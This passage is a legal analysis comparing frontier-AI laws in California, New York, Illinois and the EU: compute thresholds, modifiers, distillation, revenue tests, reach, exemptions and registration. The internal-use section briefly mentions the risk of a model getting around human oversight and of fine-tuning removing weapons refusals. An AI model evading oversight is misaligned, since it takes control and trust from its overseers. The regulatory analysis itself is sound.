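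The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. At six operations per parameter per token, the number of parameters cancels out, so using a third of the original compute means training on roughly a third as much data as the original developer did. For a dense model trained on 20 trillion tokens, a modifier would reach the threshold after about 6.7 trillion more. Ordinary fine-tuning uses less than 1% of pre-training compute, which is why the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. According to the guidelines, few modifications reach the threshold today, and it is mainly forward-looking.

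Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23). These fallback cutoffs are usually much stricter than the one based on actual compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff would be 3 × 10^25 if the compute were known, nine times the fallback. Firms that build on a model therefore usually face a stricter cutoff when its developer keeps the compute secret, unless they know enough about the architecture or hardware to make their own estimate.

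A modifier that becomes a provider needs to describe only the modification in its technical documentation, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the guidelines presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties on risk assessment, incidents and security. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. The same reasoning suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

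The one-third rule applies only to a separate company that is not acting on the original provider's behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that the original provider's own further training never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. Who counts as the modifier is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's API, the online interface that programs use to access it. The Commission would look at the facts of the case, including who controls the weights, which is an important factor.

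The rule can also leave a model above 10^25 operations with no provider responsible for its systemic risk. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold. But the second firm added compute equal to only 22% of the original, so it is not a provider, and the first firm's own model stayed below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the modification was significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

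### One model under all four laws

Firm A trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and offers it in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Firm B downloads the weights and trains them further, using either 2 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25 operations. Neither firm has any other large model. The original model is below the state threshold, so Firm A has no duties in those states. In the EU, the same model is above the 10^25 threshold, and Firm A is the provider of a systemic-risk model.

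| | B adds 2 × 10^25 | B adds 4 × 10^25 | A itself adds 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, whole-history reading | Total 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold | Total 1.3 × 10^26, above the threshold | Total 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold |
| State laws, own-compute reading | B's total 2 × 10^25, below the threshold | B's total 4 × 10^25, below the threshold | A's total 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold |
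| EU one-third rule | 22% of the original, so B is not a provider | 44% of the original, so B becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model | Does not apply, and A remains the provider of the same model |

Firm B's status under the state laws depends on whether they count all the compute used to make the model or only B's own. If B uses 2 × 10^25 operations, it could be a frontier developer in Illinois but probably isn't one in California or New York. Using 4 × 10^25 instead wouldn't change this, because the combined total is above 10^26 either way and B's own total is still far below it. If only B's own compute counts, B would have to use more than Firm A used for the original model before any state law covered it.

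In the EU, Firm B has no provider obligations if its modification uses 2 × 10^25 operations. If it uses 4 × 10^25, Firm B must assess and mitigate the modified model's systemic risks, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed a third of the original model's training compute. If Firm A had never published its compute and Firm B could not estimate it, the threshold would instead be 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the smaller modification would also make Firm B a provider.

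Firm B might also make the two modifications one after the other. The second would then use 36% of the compute behind the model it started from, and the two together would use 67% of the compute behind the original, so B would be a provider on either calculation. Three successive rounds of 2 × 10^25 are harder to classify. Each uses less than a quarter of the compute behind the model it started from, but together they also use 67% of the compute behind the original. The guidelines don't say whether to add the rounds up. A company that split one project into stages to keep each under a third would still have to explain why the result was not a significant change.

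If Firm A does the extra work itself, the state laws treat it more strictly than they treat Firm B, even though the model and the compute are the same as in Firm B's first case. Firm A becomes a frontier developer on either reading and owes a transparency report when it deploys the modified model.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) can learn to imitate the answers or reasoning of a larger one (the teacher) with much less compute than the teacher needed. Developers use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and outsiders can use it on any model they can query.

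The first text of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model. The current text does not, because legislators replaced the definition with California's, which doesn't mention distillation. The change matters more for large companies than for small ones. The first text's $100 million spending test would probably have exempted a small firm that cheaply distilled someone else's model, but not a leading developer that distilled its own.

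Under the present state laws, only the student's own training run counts. Distillation does not seem to be a "material modification" of the teacher, because the teacher's weights don't change and the student is a separate model with its own original run. The answer changes if the developer prunes a larger model, removing its less useful parts, and then trains what is left on the larger model's outputs. The student then starts from the larger model's weights, so a developer that pruned its own model would have to include the compute used to produce that model.

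Suppose a teacher model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses 500 billion parameters for each token. The developer trains a dense student model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The teacher generated 2 trillion of those tokens. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter for each token, so this took another 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations. The total of 6.5 × 10^24 is below both thresholds.

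If the developer kept only one in five of the tokens the teacher wrote, it generated 10 trillion tokens, using 10^25 operations. The EU guidelines count all of these operations if the data is not public, which raises the total to 1.45 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. Publishing the data would apparently bring the total back to 4.5 × 10^24. However, the Commission made this exception because public synthetic data may be hard to recognise, which hardly applies to a provider that generated the data itself. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, but including it would make no difference here, since 1.45 × 10^25 is about a seventh of the state threshold.

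The student would be a frontier model only if the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations counted toward its total, and none of the four laws counts them. In the states, the student's developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it or include it in the framework. An incident that involves only the student is not a critical safety incident, because the definition requires a frontier model. Illinois encourages developers to report incidents with other foundation models but does not require it. This is true even when the same developer made the teacher, and even when far more people use the student because it is cheaper.

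The EU leaves a smaller gap. The student model's provider normally still has the basic duties under Article 53, and the model can count as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities, regardless of its compute.

A provider that distils its own systemic-risk model may have further duties. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from the next, and they treat further development by the same provider as part of the original model. A student model seems to count as new if it had its own large pre-training run, and as part of the original if it was made by further training on the original base. The guidelines give no example of either case, so a provider in doubt would be wise to ask the AI Office before treating the student as exempt.

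### New versions of an existing model

The state laws require a transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", so not every update calls for a new report. None of the laws defines "substantially modified" or sets a compute figure for it.

A large frontier developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a report, and must explain in its framework how it makes that decision. It could use the amount of extra compute, a rise in scores on dangerous-capability tests, or some combination. New York requires the framework to describe this "in detail", which California and Illinois do not. Because a large developer must also comply with its own framework, a vague criterion leaves it more freedom than a precise one, which is easier to enforce. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must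 also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they have to apply the statute's wording directly.

A developer could abuse this discretion by setting a criterion so strict that only a new model would meet it. The rule against materially false or misleading statements would catch a developer that claimed to follow its criterion and didn't, but it does little to stop one from honestly applying a poor criterion. Illinois's yearly audit will let an outsider check whether the developer has followed its own criterion. Setting a fixed percentage of compute in the statute instead would miss important changes that take little compute, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons.

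The duty begins with deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A modified version needs no transparency report if it stays inside the company or if outsiders receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A version made for a single paying customer does need one if the modification is substantial.

The "existing frontier model" can also be another company's. Under this wording, a company that is already a frontier developer must report when it deploys a substantially modified version of another company's frontier model, however little compute the modification used. The dispute over whose compute counts therefore matters most for companies that have never trained a frontier model themselves.

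The EU has no equivalent of the states' "substantially modified version". The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, and it treats anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model. If one provider fine-tunes a single base model into five products, they count as one model in the EU, but in the states they could require five transparency reports or one, depending on the developer's criterion for a substantial modification.

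When versions count as one model, the provider must still keep the technical documentation up to date after the first release and assess systemic risk continuously, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. It is less clear how to count compute when a model branches. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, then makes a coding version and a chat version from it, using 1.5 × 10^24 on each. Each version used 9.5 × 10^24, including pre-training, but the model as the Commission defines it used 1.1 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, providers are to track compute over the model's entire lifecycle, which suggests adding the branches together, but the guidelines contain no example of a model that splits in two.

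## The revenue test, territorial reach and exemptions

The duties of a developer above a compute threshold also depend on the law's territorial reach and exemptions. In California, New York and Illinois, the number of duties depends on revenue as well.

### The $500 million test

All three states reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a developer that loses money can still be large. Worldwide revenue from all sources counts, because the definition is not limited to AI income or in-state sales.

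Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company can stay in the lighter category for months after its revenue passes $500 million. Suppose an independent start-up has trained a frontier model and had revenue of $400 million in 2026, and its revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in March. It does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, by which time it would have taken in about $2 billion at a steady pace. It then keeps that status for all of 2028, even if its sales collapse.

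The annualised revenue that start-ups often announce, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, does not show whether they meet the legal test. If the start-up had instead earned $38 million in January 2027, $40 million in February and $42 million in each later month, its annualised revenue would have passed $500 million in March. But its total for the year would have been $498 million, so it would not be large in 2028 either.

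The delay lets a company know its status for a full year at a time. But California and New York give a newly large developer no extra time to write its framework, so the start-up in the first example should prepare one during 2027. Illinois allows 90 days before the duty to hire an auditor begins, which here means 31 March 2028.

The affiliate rule, by contrast, can immediately make a small laboratory a large frontier developer. Suppose a laboratory with 60 employees and $5 million in revenue belongs to an industrial group that has $30 billion in revenue and has never trained a model. The laboratory becomes a large frontier developer on the day it begins a training run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations, and it must publish a framework itself. An investor with a 20% stake would not normally count as an affiliate, because it usually doesn't control the company. But the laws don't define control,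 so an investor that can appoint directors or veto budgets would be a harder case.

A takeover also raises the question of whether affiliates' revenue from before the purchase counts. If the group bought the laboratory in June 2027, the natural reading is that the laboratory became large when the purchase closed, because its new affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026. The laboratory could argue that they were not yet its affiliates in 2026.

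Revenue is a poor measure of resources for companies funded by investors. A start-up that raises $3 billion, spends most of it on a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and has no sales yet is not a large frontier developer under the revenue test. New York's repealed spending test would probably have included it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the switch to revenue as a narrowing of the category.

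### Duties of all frontier developers and of large ones

The table sorts the main state duties by who has them.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report on each new or substantially modified model it deploys | All three states | |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All three states | |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | |
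| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers, and notice to them of their rights | California, Illinois | |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | | All three states |
| Published framework, which the developer must follow | | All three states (Illinois from 2028) |
| Confidential summaries to the state of risks from internal use | | All three states |
| No materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework | | All three states |
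| Anonymous internal channel for safety staff | | California, Illinois |
| Ownership statement and a share of the state's costs | | New York, Illinois |
| Yearly independent audit | | Illinois (from 2028) |

The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers the model's dangers. A smaller frontier developer could fit the report on one page, and it doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk or publish the results if it does. Gluck rightly notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart, that smaller firms must still publish the report, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

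Few companies are likely to be in the smaller category. A developer that can pay for more than 10^26 operations usually has high revenue or a wealthy parent company, so the exceptions are mainly well-funded start-ups.

The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes them as binding on every frontier company with a model above the compute threshold in the EU. A start-up with €10 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations therefore has the same Article 55 duties as Google. Size mainly affects how much a company must report, because Article 56 provides that reporting commitments under codes of practice should reflect participants' size and capacity. A small company can therefore have less to report, but its model is still covered.

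In the three states, the start-up that raised $3 billion would have to publish the seven items and report critical safety incidents, but if it also offered the model in the EU, it would have every duty in Article 55.

### Where each law applies

New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the company is headquartered. California's text has no territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster concludes that the law may apply outside the state. Gluck adds that Governor Newsom framed the law as a blueprint beyond California's borders, but that is weak evidence of its legal reach, since a blueprint is for other governments to copy.

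California courts presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. The state's Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), and SB 53's silence on territorial reach is unlikely to overcome it. The presumption doesn't protect a developer that offers its model to Californians, because that developer acts partly in California. The lack of an explicit limit therefore matters only for a developer with no real connection to the state.

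Illinois is in between. The words "in whole or in part in this State" appear in the act's section on ownership statements but are not repeated as a limit on the rest of the act. A court could treat the omission as deliberate and give the other duties a wider reach, or it could fall back on the presumption, which Illinois courts also apply.

These differences hardly matter for American developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that developers of advanced models will offer them in all three states and the rest of the country. The differences could matter more for a foreign company, which may not offer its models in all three.

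The EU's rules for models apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission, this means making it available there for the first time, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application, and it doesn't matter where the company is established. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the market.

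A developer can reach the EU market through another company's product. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that when another firm builds a model into a system for the EU market, the original developer keeps the duties for that model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution there. A Chinese developer that licenses a model to a Korean phone maker could therefore acquire EU duties when the phones go on sale in Germany, unless the licence clearly rules out the EU market.

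The next table applies these rules to four foreign developers.

| Developer and model | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 2 × 10^26, available only in China | No limit in the text, but a court would probably not apply it | No | Probably not | No |
| Chinese, 2 × 10^26, weights published worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French, 3 × 10^25, sold worldwide | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 | Yes |
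| French, 2 × 10^26, sold only in the EU but trained partly on servers in New York | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The Chinese developer that publishes its weights would have difficulty avoiding New York's law, because the New York State Senate text covers a frontier model "operating" in the state, whoever operates it. If a company in Buffalo runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, the model is operating in New York even though its developer never dealt with anyone there. If the developer belongs to a large internet group, it would also count as a large frontier developer because of the group's worldwide revenue, so it would have to file an ownership statement before deploying the model in New York or Illinois.

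The French developer in the last row sells nothing in the United States, but New York's law still covers its model because the company trained part of it in New York. A research team in Manhattan could also bring a model under the law.

### Exemptions

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A university that sold access to a frontier model would not be exempt for that activity. Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that shares a state-backed computing centre, is fully exempt. Universities outside New York are not exempt, even if New Yorkers use their models.

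California and Illinois have no academic exemption. A university is unlikely to train a model above 10^26 operations from scratch, so the lack of an exemption would matter mainly to researchers who fine-tune a published frontier model. If the compute rule counts a model's whole training history, one small fine-tuning experiment could make a university laboratory a frontier developer. New York's exemption removes that risk for its own universities.

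All three states exclude sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation from their definitions of "deploy", and Illinois also excludes sharing one mainly for research. A developer that lets academics study an unreleased model therefore clearly owes no transparency report for giving them access in Illinois, while in California and New York it would have to argue that the study is a form of evaluation.

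Government laboratories are probably outside New York's and Illinois's laws as well. Both define a developer as a "person", and their lists of persons end with "any other nongovernmental organization".

According to the GovBuddy text, California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract forbade a developer to reveal that a certain model existed, the developer would not have to publish a transparency report about that model, but it would keep its duties for all its others. The conflict doesn't have to concern national security. In principle, a federal agency could therefore exempt a developer from parts of the law through the terms of a contract.

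New York and Illinois have no such exception. All three states let developers redact published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal or state law, which would cover many of the same cases. But a contract is not itself a law, and readers of a redacted report would still learn that the model exists. The EU's nearest equivalent is Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

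The EU's research exemption depends on a model's purpose, so a company can qualify and a university may not. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of a longer legal memorandum, reads this narrowly. It gives the example of "model organisms", which researchers train to have a particular flaw in order to study it. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service.

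Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act also exempts developers of some models released under a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and information for firms that build on the model, if they are transparent enough about the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. Systemic-risk models don't qualify. A company that publishes the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations can therefore skip much of the documentation, but if it trains the next version with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, it has all the duties of Articles 53 and 55 unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

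The state laws don't distinguish between open and closed models. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the definition includes making a model available for modification or copying.

### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use a new model themselves before anyone else can. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. A company could also keep a model's advantages for itself by never releasing it.

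Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use can be riskier than public release. Companies often give their staff "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, internal models may also have access to private code and permission to start training runs. Users, journalists and competitors may notice when something goes wrong with a released model, but outsiders can't observe an internal one.

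The state laws cover models used only internally, because they define a frontier model by its training, not its release. However, the transparency report is due only on deployment, so developers don't have to publish one for a model that never leaves the company. A large frontier developer must still explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of those risks. A smaller frontier developer has neither duty, so it would have to tell the state about an internal model only after a critical safety incident.

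Kwon and Casper object that California and New York never define "extensively" in the rule on reviewing a model before using it extensively inside the company. Illinois uses the same undefined word. A developer could decide that 30 engineers using a model every day is not extensive use. The objection is sound, but the word limits only one of the ten topics in the framework, and the topic on managing risks from internal use has no such condition. Their other objections are more serious. A company can change an internal model every day by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools, without a release that would trigger a new review. The states also receive summaries without the test data behind them, so they can't check what the summaries leave out.

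Apollo Research considers it an open question whether the EU's rules cover internal-only models. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it never offers to anyone is not on the market. Apollo Research responds that under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. Most useful internal models become part of a system, because staff need an interface and the model needs access to tools and data.

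The same recital also gives developers a counter-argument. It excludes a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion would cover a model that only summarises staff meetings, but not one that analyses users' private messages. A model that writes code for the company's next commercial model is harder to classify. The company could argue that the model isn't essential because its engineers would manage without it, but that becomes hard to defend once the model writes most of the code. Kwon and Casper, and also Apollo Research, think that this kind of work is product development, so the scientific research exemption would not apply either.

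Even if the Act covers an internal-only model, the AI Office may learn little about it. Kwon and Casper point out that under the Code of Practice the detailed model report is due when a provider places the model on the market. For an internal model, the AI Office would mainly have the provider's high-level framework and reports of any serious incidents. The Commission should at least know that the model exists, because providers must notify it when they expect to pass the compute threshold. But a developer that never intends to release the model could argue that it is not a provider, since it places nothing on the market.

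## Who decides that a developer is covered

In California, New York and Illinois, each developer decides whether it meets the definitions, and a court would rule on this only if the attorney general sued. In the EU the provider also makes the first assessment, but it must send the result to the Commission, which can reject the provider's arguments or classify a model that no provider has reported.

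### Self-classification in the state laws

Under the state laws, a developer's duties begin when it meets the definition, and the laws provide no procedure for asking whether it is covered. A frontier developer's duties can begin on the first day of a training run, because California and New York count the compute it intends to use.

A developer's status can change when its training plans change. Suppose a company that has never trained a frontier model rents chips that deliver 1.1 × 10^24 operations a day and plans to train for 80 days. The planned total is 8.8 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold, so the company is not covered. On day 60 it extends the run to 100 days, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The company becomes a frontier developer in California and New York that day, although the run does not pass 10^26 until day 91. If it had planned 100 days from the start and stopped after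 60, it would have been a frontier developer for those 60 days but probably not afterwards, since it would neither have used enough compute nor still intend to.

Illinois covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, without the words "intends to use". Planned compute should count in Illinois too, because the word "initiates" would add very little if the definition applied only after a run passed 10^26 operations. The act gives no guidance on a plan that changes during training.

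A developer could also approve a training run in stages, up to 9 × 10^25 operations at first, and decide on the rest later. Whether it already "intends" to pass the threshold would depend on its chip reservations, budget and run settings, and all of that evidence is inside the company.

California does not require a developer to tell anyone that it is covered. None of the seven items in the transparency report identifies the model as a frontier model, and the text that GovBuddy reproduces lets a developer include the report in a system card, the document in which many companies describe a model's tests and limits. Leading developers published system cards before the law existed, so a reader can't tell from the card alone whether a company published it to comply with SB 53 or voluntarily. A large frontier developer identifies itself to the Office of Emergency Services when it sends its first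 summary of risks from internal use, but those summaries are confidential. A smaller frontier developer that has not released its model and has had no critical safety incident does not have to contact the state.

A developer that wrongly decides it is not covered has no safe harbour. The acts excuse false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not a missing framework or report. A court could still take an honest mistake into account, because the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

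### The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois

New York also requires large frontier developers to identify themselves in a filing. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the General Business Law, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the section gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete statement.

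The statement must contain:

- the developer's name and every name under which it does business
- the address of its head office and of each office in New York
- its owners
- three contact persons for questions from the government

The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies than for publicly traded ones. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement only has to name those who own at least 50%. A start-up backed by venture capital might have to name a dozen past and present investors, while Google would probably have to name only its parent, Alphabet.

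The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. The statute does not require the statement to include the names of the developer's models, their training compute or the developer's revenue, which determine whether the developer is covered. However, the office designs the form and may require other information, so it could ask for all three.

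New York allows no grace period for the filing. A start-up that becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028 needs a current statement that day if it is still running its model in the state. A company already above the revenue threshold needs one on the day it decides to extend a run beyond 10^26 operations. Filing early would be prudent, if the office accepts statements from companies that do not yet qualify.

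The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). More full-time staff were to follow within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT opened its filing portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to file the statement, which state officials call registering.

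The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. That is a safe inference from their revenue and the scale of their models, but it is not an official classification. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the statute nor the governor's announcement names a covered company; the outlet is little known, but it cites both documents. The portal requires a login, and as of 12 November the state had not said who had registered. The office must eventually publish a list of filers without their contact details.

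It is less clear whether the public will see who owns the developers. New York's act withholds only the contact details from the published list, which suggests that the rest could appear there. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the state's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could request one, and the developer would have to rely on the ordinary exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep it private.

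Large frontier developers also pay the cost of administering the law in "pro rata shares", but the statute doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or proportional to revenue. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. If the office recovered all of that in one year in equal shares, eight developers would each pay $1.3 million, and four would each pay $2.6 million. Companies that file therefore have a financial reason to point out rivals that haven't.

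After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer that fails to file or to correct false information $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A year of the daily charge comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to be covered. The attorney general might also treat a missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which carries a much higher maximum penalty. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against companies that don't register. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

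Illinois copied most of New York's rules. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists four Senate amendments and none from the House, so the enacted text should match the version that the Senate passed on 21 May 2026. The two acts have the same ownership rules, published list, $1,000-a-day penalty and start date. Their penalty clauses also share a drafting slip, a reference to a "large frontier model", which neither act defines. The main difference is that Illinois requires renewal every year. Illinois also gives more detail than New York on what developers pay. Each pays a share of the estimated cost for the current year and of any deficit from earlier years.

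### Notification, rebuttal and designation in the EU

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know early, because they have to reserve chips and money long before a large run. The company that planned 80 days of training would pass 10^25 operations on the tenth day. Its plan made that certain, so the two weeks could begin, and even end, before training started.

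The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption, so a provider whose model matched the best in the world after 8 × 10^24 operations would also have to notify the Commission. It would have to determine from test results that its model qualified, which means that here the EU relies on self-classification as much as the states do.

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can submit arguments with its notification that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, and the model then keeps its classification. Article 52 doesn't suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

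Article 52 requires a provider contesting the presumption of systemic risk to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no such risk "due to its specific characteristics". Being somewhat behind the leading models is neither exceptional nor specific to one model. Read literally, though, the definition of high-impact capabilities would make it easy to win on that ground, because it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations used only a twenty-fifth of the compute of the largest known run, and nearly every provider between the European and American thresholds could make a similar argument. If the Commission accepted it, the presumption would cover little more than the few companies at the very front.

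A provider would have a better chance arguing that its model is unusual, such as a video generator with weak reasoning, or that a training run failed and produced test results far below what its compute would predict. An argument based on safeguards would probably fail, because Article 55 is partly meant to make providers build safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them.

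The Commission can also act without a notification. If it learns of a systemic-risk model that the provider has not reported, it may designate that model. It may also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. For these decisions it uses the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

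- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including unusual ones such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed from 10,000 registered business users
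- the number of registered end users

Suppose a provider trains a very efficient model with 6 × 10^24 operations, and 12,000 European companies register to use it. The Commission may presume that the model has a high impact on the market, but it would still have to consider whether the model's overall capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Registrations undercount the reach of open-weight models, since a company can download the weights from a third party without registering with the developer.

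A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. It could also challenge the designation in the EU's General Court. A developer in the three states has no comparable decision to challenge, and would normally dispute whether it is covered when it is sued.

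As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation or any decision on a provider's rebuttal. Disputes could be going on in private, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish the arguments it receives. The article does require the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the Commission doesn't appear to have done so yet. A list would help companies that modify someone else's model, because their duties depend partly on whether the original has systemic risk.

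### Who can move the thresholds

Only the EU lets an executive body change the compute figure.

| | Who can change the figures | How | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Legislature | New statute | Department of Technology recommends changes every year, first by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Legislature | New statute | DIGIT's yearly report may recommend changes, first due 1 January 2028 |
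| Illinois | Legislature | New statute | The agency's yearly report may recommend changes, first due by 1 January 2029 |
| EU | Commission | Delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block | No fixed date; the Commission must act when technical progress makes it necessary |

The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure, add benchmarks or other indicators, and update Annex XIII through a delegated act, which is a regulation that amends details of a law under powers the law grants. It must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three months. The Commission could therefore change the figure within a year.

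Changing the definitions will normally take longer in California. The Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but its recommendations are not binding. If the legislature adopted the first set of recommendations during 2027, the new definitions would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, because most California statutes take effect the January after the governor signs them.

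Under the Department's instructions, the frontier model definition should apply to models "at the frontier", which suggests a higher threshold as training runs grow. The frontier developer definition should apply to companies that are themselves at the frontier, which would rule out a student fine-tuning a downloaded model. The Department's brief for this review doesn't include finding a way to cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

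The statute requires the Department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of interested parties, whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. With a training compute threshold, developers can easily tell in advance whether they will be covered, but outsiders would find it hard to verify the result because the records are private. With a test based on benchmark scores, outsiders could more easily verify the result for any model they can use, but developers would find it hard to tell before training whether they will be covered. The Department must also align its definitions with any federal definition that fits the purposes of the act.

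New York's office has more power than California's agencies, but it probably can't change either figure. Section 1429 allows it to adopt rules "to implement" the article, and a rule that replaced 10^26 with 10^25 would contradict the statute. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health council's smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The office could still specify how developers should estimate compute, or whether a company that modifies a model must count the original developer's operations, and either rule could change who is covered.

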